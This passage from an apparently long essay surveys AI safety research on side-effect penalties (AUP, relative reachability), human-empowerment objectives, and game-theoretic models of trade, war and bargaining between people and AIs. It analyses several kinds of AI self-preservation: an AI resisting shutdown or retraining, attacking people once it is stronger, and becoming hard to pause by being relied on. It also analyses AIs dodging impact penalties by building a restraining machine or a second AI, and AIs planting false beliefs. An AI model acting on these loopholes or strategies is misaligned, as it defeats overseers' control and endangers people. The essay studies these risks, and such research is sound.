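| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, an earlier method | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The failures show that the choice of baseline matters. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop any change, including a delivery that someone is waiting for. In the vase test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have destroyed it. If the agent compares the result with a world in which it never acted, it keeps incurring a penalty while the vase is intact, so it puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Full AUP avoids both mistakes by comparing each action with doing nothing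 at that moment.

The penalty must also compare outcomes far enough ahead. With staying switched on as the only auxiliary goal and a discount factor of 0.996, an agent can attain a utility of 250 by disabling its off-switch now and 249 by waiting one step, because it could still disable the switch afterwards. The penalty depends on this difference, so it is very small. The version that passed compares acting and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout.

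Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved from worlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. Patterns of cells live and die by simple rules, and the agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. The reward doesn't depend on the green patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them. The agent had a single auxiliary goal. It came from a neural network that took what the agent saw while wandering at random and compressed it into one number. The table compares this agent with one that learned by the same algorithm without a penalty.

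| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% as many | higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% as many | about the same |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% as many | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |

Agents that protected the green patterns sometimes earned more reward, perhaps because the penalty helped them learn. An agent that already played perfectly could not gain in this way. When Turner and colleagues made the penalty weight λ large enough, the agent stopped moving. They tested agents on the same levels they had used for training. Nobody else in SafeLife has goals, so these results are about damage to things rather than conflict with people.

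### Can an AI's options stand in for people's?

The AUP formula doesn't mention people. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, host Daniel Filan asked Turner why the formula should measure the robot's abilities when a broken vase is a loss to the vase's owner. Turner answered that it is much easier to specify what a robot can do than what a person can do. If people can correct the robot, and it can still do what they want, they can still get what they want through it. Turner agreed that this assumes the AI accepts correction. Otherwise, the AI might keep pursuing a modest version of the wrong goal indefinitely.

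The argument also fails when the robot serves someone else. Suppose a household robot puts a heavy box in front of the daughter's door. AUP penalises this only lightly, because the robot can easily move the box away and AUP gives small penalties to actions the agent can easily reverse. But the daughter can't lift the box. If the robot obeys her, she is delayed by a few seconds, but if it obeys only her father, she can't get out on her own.

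Turner's second argument applies to much more capable AIs and doesn't require them to be useful to anyone. If his catastrophic convergence conjecture is right, an AI with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to take it from people. Turner's essay series *Reframing Impact* sums up the resulting instruction to the AI as "Make paperclips" without gaining power. The AI would leave people's attainable utility intact without knowing who they are or what they want.

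Turner explains in *Attainable Utility Preservation: Scaling to Superhuman* (2020) how a clever AI could gain power without triggering the penalty. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to survive. The AI builds a machine that watches it and, whenever it tries to maximise survival, keeps its chance of surviving at the original level. The AI's measured ability to survive never rises, while its ability to achieve its real goal can rise without limit.

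Turner closes the loophole by penalising the AI for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. This penalty no longer protects vases, since smashing one rarely makes an AI much better at anything. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, found another way to avoid the penalty, in which the AI builds a second AI with the same goal and programs it to restrain the first. The first AI could then achieve no more by acting than by doing nothing, so its penalty would be zero, while the second AI pursued the goal without any penalty.

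Turner largely accepted this objection but thought a better design might remove the incentive. At the end of the same series, he gave a 65% probability that some version of AUP solves the side-effect problem for a very wide range of real tasks, provided the AI is less capable than people. He gave only a 25% probability that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. By the time of the podcast, he was less excited about using AUP on very powerful AIs. Even if someone invented a reliable way to limit an AI's impact, he expected competing companies to keep raising the limit.

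### Future tasks, and the person eating sushi

Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues give this idea a firmer foundation. They argue that side effects matter because they can prevent the agent from doing other tasks we may later want done in the same place, such as putting flowers in a vase it has broken.

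They therefore reward the agent for its ability to carry out a future task, which it doesn't yet know. Each task i is to reach some goal state, and F(i) is the probability of getting that task. If the agent would need N<sub>i</sub>(s) steps from state s, its extra reward on finishing the present task in a world without chance is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{N_i(s)}$$

where β sets the importance of future tasks. An older method rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state. That method is no help with an omelette, because the agent has to break eggs. Once it can't restore the starting state, it loses no more by setting the kitchen on fire as well. With many possible future tasks, the fire costs far more than the eggs.

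But this reward can create a new conflict. If a person is eating sushi, any future task that needs the sushi will soon be impossible, so the agent has an incentive to take it away. People use up options all the time, often because that is what the options were for. An AI that values open options for their own sake would therefore have a reason to interfere with ordinary life.

Krakovna and colleagues solve this with an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it. If the reference agent would need N′<sub>i</sub> steps, the value of the task becomes γ raised to the larger of N<sub>i</sub> and N′<sub>i</sub>. Here is an example with invented distances and γ = 0.9:

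| Future task | What the agent does now | Steps for the agent | Steps for the reference agent | Value without reference | Value with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the vase | Leaves the vase alone | 3 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Fill the vase | Breaks the vase | impossible | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve the sushi | Lets the person eat | impossible | impossible | 0 | 0 |
| Serve the sushi | Takes the sushi | 2 | impossible | 0.81 | 0 |

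The agent still loses by breaking the vase but no longer gains by taking the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, no behaviour earns more of this extra reward than doing nothing, and the incentives are the same as under relative reachability. In their gridworlds, the version without a reference agent interfered, while the version with one avoided both interference and side effects.

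Both baselines can lead to bad behavior. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. AUP's baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted, where the door stays shut and the vase survives. But that baseline led AUP to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Filan gives a more serious example of the same problem, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

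Filan suggested treating effects that pass through other people's choices differently from those that pass through natural processes such as the wind, or treating the purpose of a task differently from the steps towards it. Turner expected both distinctions to get messy. Doing nothing is also not always a cautious default. For example, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour could crash if it stopped steering.

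With a good baseline, these methods can keep an AI from leaving people with fewer options than they would have if the AI were passive, at least where the AI's options rise and fall with theirs. They give the AI no reason to improve on that baseline. For example, if someone's house would flood with a passive AI, the flood doesn't count as a side effect, so the AI has a reason to turn off the water only if its task provides one.

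### Putting other people into the objective

An AI's objective can also include what happens to others directly. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari et al., 2022) adds other agents' expected future rewards to the AI's own reward. Changing the weights produced gridworld behaviour ranging from self-centred to selfless. A robot with this objective would have a reason to keep the daughter's door clear even if it could move the box at any time, because her loss would lower its own reward. However, the robot would need some idea of what she wants.

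*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer et al., 2022) describes an AI that learns to help another agent without knowing that agent's goals. The AI learns to increase the number of states the other agent can reach, for example by opening a door. In three simulated environments, it did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and in some cases better.

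*AvE* ("assistance via empowerment", 2020) uses a similar objective to help a person whose goal the AI doesn't know. Because empowerment is hard to compute, the method measures how widely the final states would vary if actions were random. Such measures also count options nobody wants, as in the arrangement with seven useless switches. An objective that covers only one person can also lead an AI to trap another, as in Disempower-Grid.

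### An AI whose only aim is human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI whose only objective is to increase people's power and spread it fairly. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), revises the mathematics, and the formulas here come from that version.

The AI has a model of how the world works and of how people would behave if they had various goals. It doesn't try to work out which goals they actually have. A goal g is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The person's capability for that goal, C, is 1 once the goal is reached. Until then it is

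$$C_h^{g}(s)=\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h^{g}(s')\right]$$

where h is the person, s′ is the next state and γ<sub>h</sub> is a discount factor. If everything ends before the person reaches the goal, C is 0. It is therefore the probability that the person would reach the goal, reduced for delay. POWER assumes perfect play, but this probability allows for a person's mistakes, habits and beliefs about what others will do.

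The person's power, in bits, combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

The parameter ζ is greater than 1, which rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. At that value, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, can reach any one of the four with probability 1/2, so they have log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits, even though more outcomes are possible.

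To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where a larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has least. With two people and ξ = 1, the scores are:

| Alice's power | Bob's power | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.00 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | −0.09 |
| 100 bits | 0 bits | 0.00 |

In the first three rows, Alice and Bob have a total of 4 bits, but the score falls as the split becomes less equal. As long as Bob has no power, the AI cannot raise the score above 0 by helping Alice.

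Heitzig and Potham deliberately built in this aversion to inequality because their main worry is that some people will be disempowered, and they appeal to the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights. They require the score to rise when power is transferred from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their positions. They also require that, for some losses to one person, no gain to another who was equally powerful can make up for them. Requirements like these, together with more technical conditions, lead to the formula.

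The protection for each person weakens as more people stand to gain from that person's loss. Suppose everyone has 1 bit of power, and the AI could take one person's power away to benefit k others. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to the others can justify this if k is at most 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1. At ξ = 1, the example value in their first paper, this guarantee holds only when one other person benefits. With two others, raising each from 1 bit to 3 is enough to outweigh the loss. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would take a ξ of about 20, and against gains to everyone else on Earth, about 33. At such values, the score depends almost entirely on the least powerful people, and the AI would give up large benefits to everyone else for tiny benefits to them.

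Two further steps combine the scores over time and over possible futures, giving extra weight to the times and outcomes in which people have the least power. The AI then favours actions with a high long-term score but doesn't always take the highest. Heitzig and Potham expect their formula to miss some aspects of power, and fully maximising the score could sacrifice those aspects, as in the fixed-budget theorem.

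### What such an AI would do

In small models, Heitzig and Potham worked out how this AI would treat people:

- **It limits the number of options it offers.** More options are worth less to someone who often picks the wrong one. If β measures how reliably a person chooses, the best number is about (e<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 options. The person would then pick the one they wanted only about 53% of the time, compared with 69% if there were ten, so the formula still favours rather long menus.
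- **It asks for confirmation.** Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the AI obeys at once, the person's capability for what they meant is 0.89. If it asks once for confirmation, the figure is 0.96. Asking twice is slightly worse than asking once, because of the delay and the extra chances for error.
- **It makes binding promises.** In the 2025 version, the AI models people as planning for the worst action it hasn't ruled out. By ruling out more actions, it lets them make better plans.
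- **It usually allows people to pause it but not to destroy it.** A pause takes away its help for a while, but destruction would take it away for good.

Heitzig and Potham don't prove their other predictions. They expect the AI to split resources equally between people unless the benefits of concentrating them are very large. They also expect it to follow social norms, and to withhold the means to cause harm unless it thinks people are unlikely to use them for harm.

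Some of the predictions are less welcome. The AI might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them coordinate. It might also gain power faster than people do, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem if human power grows too.

The prediction about the off-switch seems to me the most troubling for design, because the AI becomes less willing to accept a pause the more people depend on it.

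An AI could become hard to switch off simply by being useful. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small, constant chance that it will start acting at random or even against people. It would then have a reason to keep people from relying on it too much. They also call for independent attempts to break the whole approach and leave tests in large environments with real people to later work.

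### Costs and conflicts

Any penalty of this kind can make an AI less useful. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the level, so the agent could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty for this was exactly λ and the reward for reaching the goal was 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tests a penalty inspired by AUP on language-model agents. It penalises an action for scoring differently from a cautious default, using scores from weaker models instead of attainable utilities. In a text adventure, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the same reward. But in a programming test where the researchers sometimes told the stronger model to plant security flaws, cutting the share of flawed fixes from 55% to 5% also cut the share of problems solved from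 29% to 14.3%. The test exaggerates the trade-off somewhat, since the safe alternatives were always produced with less work.

Designers also have to decide which options count. Filan pointed out that an auxiliary goal could concern the position of every air molecule in a room, which nobody cares about and which changes whenever anyone moves. In response, Turner proposed describing auxiliary goals in the same terms as the AI's task. A contributor to the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* suspects that identifying the side effects that matter will take about as much human input as teaching an AI human values, in which case designers could just teach it the values.

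Heitzig and Potham's measure gives every possible goal the same weight, so the ability to poison a well adds as much to a person's power as the ability to drink from it. The AI has a reason to prevent the poisoning only because the victims would lose power. Someone who cares about a single goal may also object when the AI slightly lowers their chance of reaching it to give them many options they will never use.

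Giving everyone more options can't settle a dispute over something that only one person can have. Suppose Alice and Bob can each reach two goals for certain, and a lakeside house would let its owner reach two more. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, their combined score is 0 without the house and 0.42 if either of them owns it. If a coin toss will decide who gets it, the score until then is only 0.32, because neither can rely on the extra goals. The score is therefore higher if one of them gets the house straight away, whichever of them it is, but many people would think the coin toss fairer. It might be better to let Alice and Bob settle it themselves, with whoever wants the house more paying the other for it.

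## Trade and peace between people and AIs

Two sides can make a trade like Alice and Bob's over the lakeside house without sharing a goal or caring about each other, and such trades often work best when the two want different things. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI whose only aim is to discover prime numbers. It has no use for a vaccine formula, so it could give one to people in return for maintenance on its computers.

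The farmers in Fruit Market found gains of this kind, but each was better than some of the others at picking one kind of fruit. Such gains are harder to see when an AI does everything better than people, because it then seems to have no reason to buy anything from them.

### Why a better worker hires a worse one

Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour on research or on care:

| | Research made in an hour | Care made in an hour |
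|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 units | 50 units |
| Person | 1 unit | 4 units |

The AI is better at both tasks, which economists call an absolute advantage. But to make 4 units of care, the AI must give up 8 units of research, while the person gives up only 1. What a producer gives up is its opportunity cost. The person's opportunity cost for care is lower than the AI's, so the person has a comparative advantage in care.

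If the person trades 4 units of care for 4 units of research, an hour's work brings the person 4 units of research instead of 1. The AI gives up 4 units of research instead of the 8 it would forgo by providing the care itself. Both are better off if the AI gives any amount between 1 and 8 units of research for the 4 units of care.

An AI that became ten times better at both tasks would still give up 8 units of research to make the 4 units of care a person makes in an hour, so the person's hour would be worth just as much to it. If the AI became ten times better at research alone, that hour would be worth up to 80 units of research. The person loses out when the AI improves at care alone. An AI that could make 200 units of care an hour would give at most 2 units of research for the person's 4 units of care, and at 400 units an hour there would be nothing to gain from trading.

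The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) used comparative advantage in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to argue that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than they are at every task. The argument requires AI labour to be scarce. A program can copy itself, so it doesn't run out of hours as a person does, but every copy needs computing power, which is limited at any given time.

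In Smith's example, the computing power an AI doctor uses for one appointment creates $1,000 of value, but it would create $2,000 if an AI engineer used it. A human doctor creates only $200 of value in the same appointment. The human should still see the patient, because the computing power is worth more in engineering.

Technologists often reply that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that cheaper computing makes society richer, and a richer society demands more from AI, which raises the opportunity cost of using AI for its least valuable tasks. This argument holds only if the AI or its owners always have a better use for more computing power. The prime-hunting AI does, because there are infinitely many primes. Its insatiable goal therefore gives it a reason to keep hiring people, although in the ten-unit budget people were safer with an AI whose goal could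 be satisfied.

Another reply, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that the model relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world with strong AI. One is that keeping the worker costs the AI nothing.

### When people and AIs need the same energy

People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. Suppose the energy that supports the person for an hour would let the AI make 10 more units of research. The person's care saves the AI only 8 units, so the AI would do better by using the energy itself, even if the person worked for nothing.

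The person could lose the energy without any violence. If the energy they need for an hour costs 10 units of research and an hour's work earns at most 8, they can't afford to live. Someone who owned a power station would be fine, because they could keep some of the energy and sell the rest. When people and AIs compete for the same input, owning it may protect people better than having a useful skill.

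Smith makes an exception for this case, which he compares to that of horses. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor car arrived, but they needed urban land and human care, and people found more profitable uses for both. Smith also mentions agribusiness, which uses most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves nearby households short.

He doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that other bottlenecks hold back computing. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve. Salib and Goldstein accept the energy exception too, but point out that a very capable AI might help build working fusion reactors and then run short of chips rather than energy.

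Data centres already compete with people for energy and land. When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he added that it could be read as a case for laws to stop them from taking too much of either, though perhaps not for the hard cap that US senator Bernie Sanders wants. A household that pays more for electricity because of a data centre is losing out to the owners and customers of the company that runs it, not to an AI with its own goal. The household may be no better off for that, but it can appeal to regulators and voters, who still have power over the company.

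### What happens to wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages approach the opportunity cost of the computing needed to reproduce what people do. In the example, the computing needed for an hour of care could instead produce 8 units of research, so 8 units is the most the AI would trade for that hour. If many AIs compete to hire the person, the amount they offer should rise towards that limit.

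Labour's share of total income still falls towards zero as more AIs are added. The person's 8 units are about 7% of a total of 108 when one AI makes research, and less than 0.01% of the total when a thousand do. The person earns the same amount in both cases, so a shrinking share of income doesn't by itself mean that anyone has become poorer.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work. In his account, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) explained his reasoning that much of what people do for a living isn't important enough to automate.

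None of this guarantees that wages will stay as high as they are now. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage can't be used to predict the level of wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. Smith himself cites a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages fall sharply, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only people could do. Workers in that position would be better off trading with AIs than not trading, but could still be worse off than before AI arrived.

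### Why fighting is wasteful

Trade also requires each side to respect what the other owns. An AI that could take the energy might not bother to buy it, but taking things by force has drawbacks.

Suppose the stronger side has a 70% chance of winning a war and taking everything, and each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the total by fighting. Fighting is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the stronger side and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the weaker. Any split that gives the stronger side between 0.6 and 0.8 of the total is better than war for both. This is Fearon's argument about dividing 100 dollars, but with unequal odds.

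The range of possible deals is 0.2 wide, which equals the total the two sides would waste by fighting. Changing the odds of victory moves the range without narrowing it. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, its share runs from 0.8 to 1, so a peaceful deal is still possible, but the weaker side gets at most a fifth.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this model to AIs that have roughly human abilities and whose goals conflict with people's. He thinks there is a significant risk of war even if both sides act rationally, because they may disagree about who would win or be unable to trust each other's promises.

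### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose the AI puts its chance of victory at 70%, while people put theirs at 60%. With the same costs, the AI won't accept less than 0.6 and people won't accept less than 0.5. These shares add up to more than the whole, so no deal satisfies both. Peace fails because the two sides' combined overconfidence, 0.3, is greater than the combined cost of war, 0.2.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's odds in a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. There has never been a war between people and AIs to learn from, and such a war might involve new weapons. Each side might also bluff about its strength.

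Goldstein expects people and AIs to analyse evidence differently, which could lead them to disagree about the odds. Difficulty in estimating the odds doesn't cause disagreement by itself, since both sides could be equally unsure and reach similar estimates. He also worries that many people will assume AIs can never be more than docile tools, and so see no need to bargain with them.

### Promises that a stronger AI could break

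Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war may still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose people and an AI can divide one unit of resources this year and another next year. People have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10% chance next year. Each side loses 0.1 units by fighting, and the winner takes all the resources from then on.

If people attack now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 units. If they wait, the AI can give them at most 1 unit this year. Next year it will not need to offer them anything, because fighting would then be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to them. People therefore do better by attacking now.

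War still leaves both sides worse off than a peaceful split would. If people got 0.7 units each year, they would have 1.4 in total and the AI would have 0.6. With war, people get 1.3 and the AI gets 0.5. The AI would be willing to promise this split, but once it is stronger, nothing makes it keep the promise.

Goldstein expects AI to keep growing more powerful, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers use more data and computing power, and perhaps faster if AIs improve themselves. He cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties may be able to adjust their bargains when power shifts gradually, which makes sudden jumps more dangerous.

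Some concessions would change the balance of power. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it would be slightly stronger in the next negotiation, while accepting an off-switch would make it weaker. Compromise on either point is difficult because it would affect every later bargain.

A war between people and AIs might also be harder to contain than one between countries. Countries can sometimes agree to spare each other's cities or civilians because both have them. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein's suggestions include better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and a territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect. He also suggests giving AIs property and contract rights to encourage trade, a proposal he develops with Salib.

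### A legal way out of the conflict

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, begin with a game in which people and an AI each choose once whether to attack. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have a different goal. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
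| The AI leaves people alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack even though both would prefer mutual peace.

Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes people and AIs towards this game. An AI is its developer's property, and a company has a strong incentive to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The company gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back. Threatening the AI with legal penalties does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

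A right not to be deleted might not stop people from exploiting AIs. When people exploit an AI that obeys, the right could raise the AI's payoff in the model from 0 to 1,500 and lower people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI would then prefer obeying to fighting, which would give it 1,000, and people would still prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000.

But this solution is fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI from fighting. That would leave them with no more than 2,999, so they would do better by leaving it alone, and the arrangement would collapse. People also lose something whenever they honour the right, which gives the AI a reason to doubt that they will.

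### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. Without property rights, anyone could take what an AI earned, and without protection from harm, people could get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

A court can enforce a contract to exchange computing time for a vaccine, but a contract not to go to war would be useless because the winner could destroy the courts. In the model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

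The number is only an illustration, but the calculation leaves out impatience. If the discount factor per exchange is γ, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges are needed, but at 0.99 even endless trade is worth only 300, so no number of exchanges would be enough. A discount factor very close to 1 is plausible if the parties make thousands of exchanges a day. The comparison therefore depends on how quickly trade creates value relative to what an attacker could seize.

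The model also fixes a successful attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier earnings. Past trade would then be no reason to hold back, and peace would last only if each side always expected at least 1,667 more exchanges. An AI that foresaw people's work losing its value might attack while it was still trading with them.

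Even when trade is worth more than attacking, mutual attack remains a Nash equilibrium, as mutual grabbing was for the patient agents at the fishing ground. If each side can earn 5,001 from trade, attacking becomes the better choice for a side that sees just over a 0.1% chance that the other will attack. If trade is worth 6,000, the threshold rises to 50%. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still weak, to show that people intend to cooperate.

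Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings offer some support for the general mechanism, but the traders studied differed from AIs, which may be able to copy themselves and may expect to make human work obsolete within a few years.

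### Which AIs the plan leaves out

The proposal applies to AIs of moderate power, a broad category around human level. People can control weaker AIs without giving them rights. An AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, and had nothing to gain from trade, would have no reason to honour a contract.

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could be far more capable than people and still not belong in that last group, because it might lose a war or people might destroy the resources it wanted. They suggest a system that would cripple production of advanced AI chips if an AI tried to take over. This could do great harm to the AI and much less to people, but people would have to build the system and convince the AI that they would use it.

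The most serious objection is that rights could help a moderately powerful AI become an unstoppable one. It could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence, and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein reply that their model predicts war without rights, so rights would at worst delay it. They accept that the delay could make the eventual war more dangerous for people, who might have beaten the AI earlier.

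Salib and Goldstein's reply depends on the original game being a prisoner's dilemma. If a surprise attack yielded 2,500 instead of 5,000, leaving each other alone would be an equilibrium even without new rights. Giving the AI a way to gain power could then endanger a workable peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

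To keep AIs from becoming too powerful for the arrangement to work, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI could lose money or its permission to trade if it improved itself without human oversight or invested in weapons. They would also deny AIs any general right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private.

These restrictions address the problem of shifting power described in Goldstein's paper on war, but they don't remove it. Computing power is one of the main things an AI would want to buy, and it could make the AI stronger. People would have to keep checking how the AI used what they sold it, and stay strong enough to stop it if it broke the rules.

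## Bargaining with an AI that no longer needs people

Trade and legal rights can prevent war between people and an AI while the AI still gains something from people or could still lose a war against them. Mohseni asks what happens as both reasons for peace disappear, and compares the peaceful deal with the world before AI, whereas most earlier work on bargaining between people and AIs compares peace with war.

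### The model

People and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff rises with their share, though each extra bit adds less than the last:

$$u_H(x)=1-e^{-sx}$$

Here s measures how much people can do with what they have. Before AI, people hold everything and s is 1, so their baseline payoff is about 0.63. AI technology raises s. At s = 4, people need only a quarter of the resources, a share written as x<sub>h</sub>, to do as well as before.

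The AI uses its part to produce whatever it wants, such as paperclips or prime numbers. Its output is

$$G(x)=\begin{cases}\kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x\ge\bar{x}\\ \kappa\theta(1-x) & \text{if } x<\bar{x}\end{cases}$$

The AI's capability, κ, is how much it produces from all the resources when people help. People can help only if they get at least x̄, the share that sustains their work and institutions. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without their help. At θ = 0 it produces nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it is just as productive without them.

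The AI may also care about people. Its full payoff is

$$u_A(x)=(1-\alpha)\,G(x)+\alpha\,u_H(x)$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to their payoff. The other three quantities affect the bargaining:

- People's cost of conflict, δ, is the fraction of their old payoff that they lose if bargaining fails.
- The AI's cost of conflict, γ, is the output it loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce. Mohseni usually sets this to zero.
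- The AI's bargaining power, p, covers advantages such as patience and speed.

The predicted deal is the division of resources that maximises (people's gain)^(1 − p) × (the AI's gain)^p, where each side's gain is measured from its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. This applies even without formal negotiations, as long as each side affects the other and their disagreement points influence how they divide the resources.

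### What an AI that doesn't care will pay

Suppose α and γ are both zero. Alone with all the resources, the AI produces κθ. If it leaves people a share x that is large enough to sustain their work, it produces κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from a deal only if x is less than 1 − θ, while people do better than before AI only if x is greater than x<sub>h</sub>. A share that benefits both sides exists exactly when

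$$\theta<1-\max(\bar{x},\,x_h)$$

At s = 4, people need a quarter share. If sustaining their work takes no more than that, the AI's independence must stay below 0.75 for them to get it. An AI that could do 80% as well without people would give them at most a fifth, which is less than they need.

The AI's capability doesn't affect whether a deal is possible, because it multiplies equally what the AI produces with people and what it produces without them. A very capable AI can therefore be a good partner if it still depends on people. Better technology allows a deal at higher levels of independence (θ). At s = 20, people need only a twentieth of the resources, so a deal is possible until θ reaches 0.95. But at θ = 1, every unit the AI leaves to people is a pure loss to it, however little they need.

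Comparative advantage keeps θ below 1, but what people add must also be worth more to the AI than the share they need, as in the earlier example of the AI that wanted people's energy.

People may not get a good deal even when one exists. In the model with s = 4, x̄ = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, people would get about 0.32 if bargaining failed, compared with 0.63 before AI.

| AI's independence | Limit on people's share | People's payoff, equal bargaining power | People's payoff, AI has nearly all the power |
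|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.32 | 0.32 |

At an independence of 0.6, giving people any share between 25% and 40% would leave both sides above their baselines, but equal bargaining gives people only 23%. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people end up with half of what they used to have, even when the AI can produce nothing without them. People accept this because a breakdown would be no better for them. As with the even split of ten units, the deal is peaceful and efficient but leaves people worse off than before the AI arrived.

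In Mohseni's illustration, the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, and people need a third of the resources. People fall below their baseline when the AI is about one-third independent, but deals that benefit both remain possible until it is two-thirds independent. Competition between AIs for human partners would raise people's share, but only up to the limit in the table.

In a similar case from biology, the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, after it acquired another way to do an essential job that they had done. Most complex cells have kept theirs for over a billion years. A very unequal relationship can also last when the stronger partner controls the weaker one's breeding, as people do with domesticated animals, but people who hope for a partnership with AI presumably don't want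 to be in the animals' position.

### How much care is enough

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, it leaves them something only if it cares about them. To leave people the share they need, it must give up κx<sub>h</sub> of its own output, and people get their old payoff b<sub>H</sub>, which is 0.63. Weighing the two by the AI's care gives a minimum:

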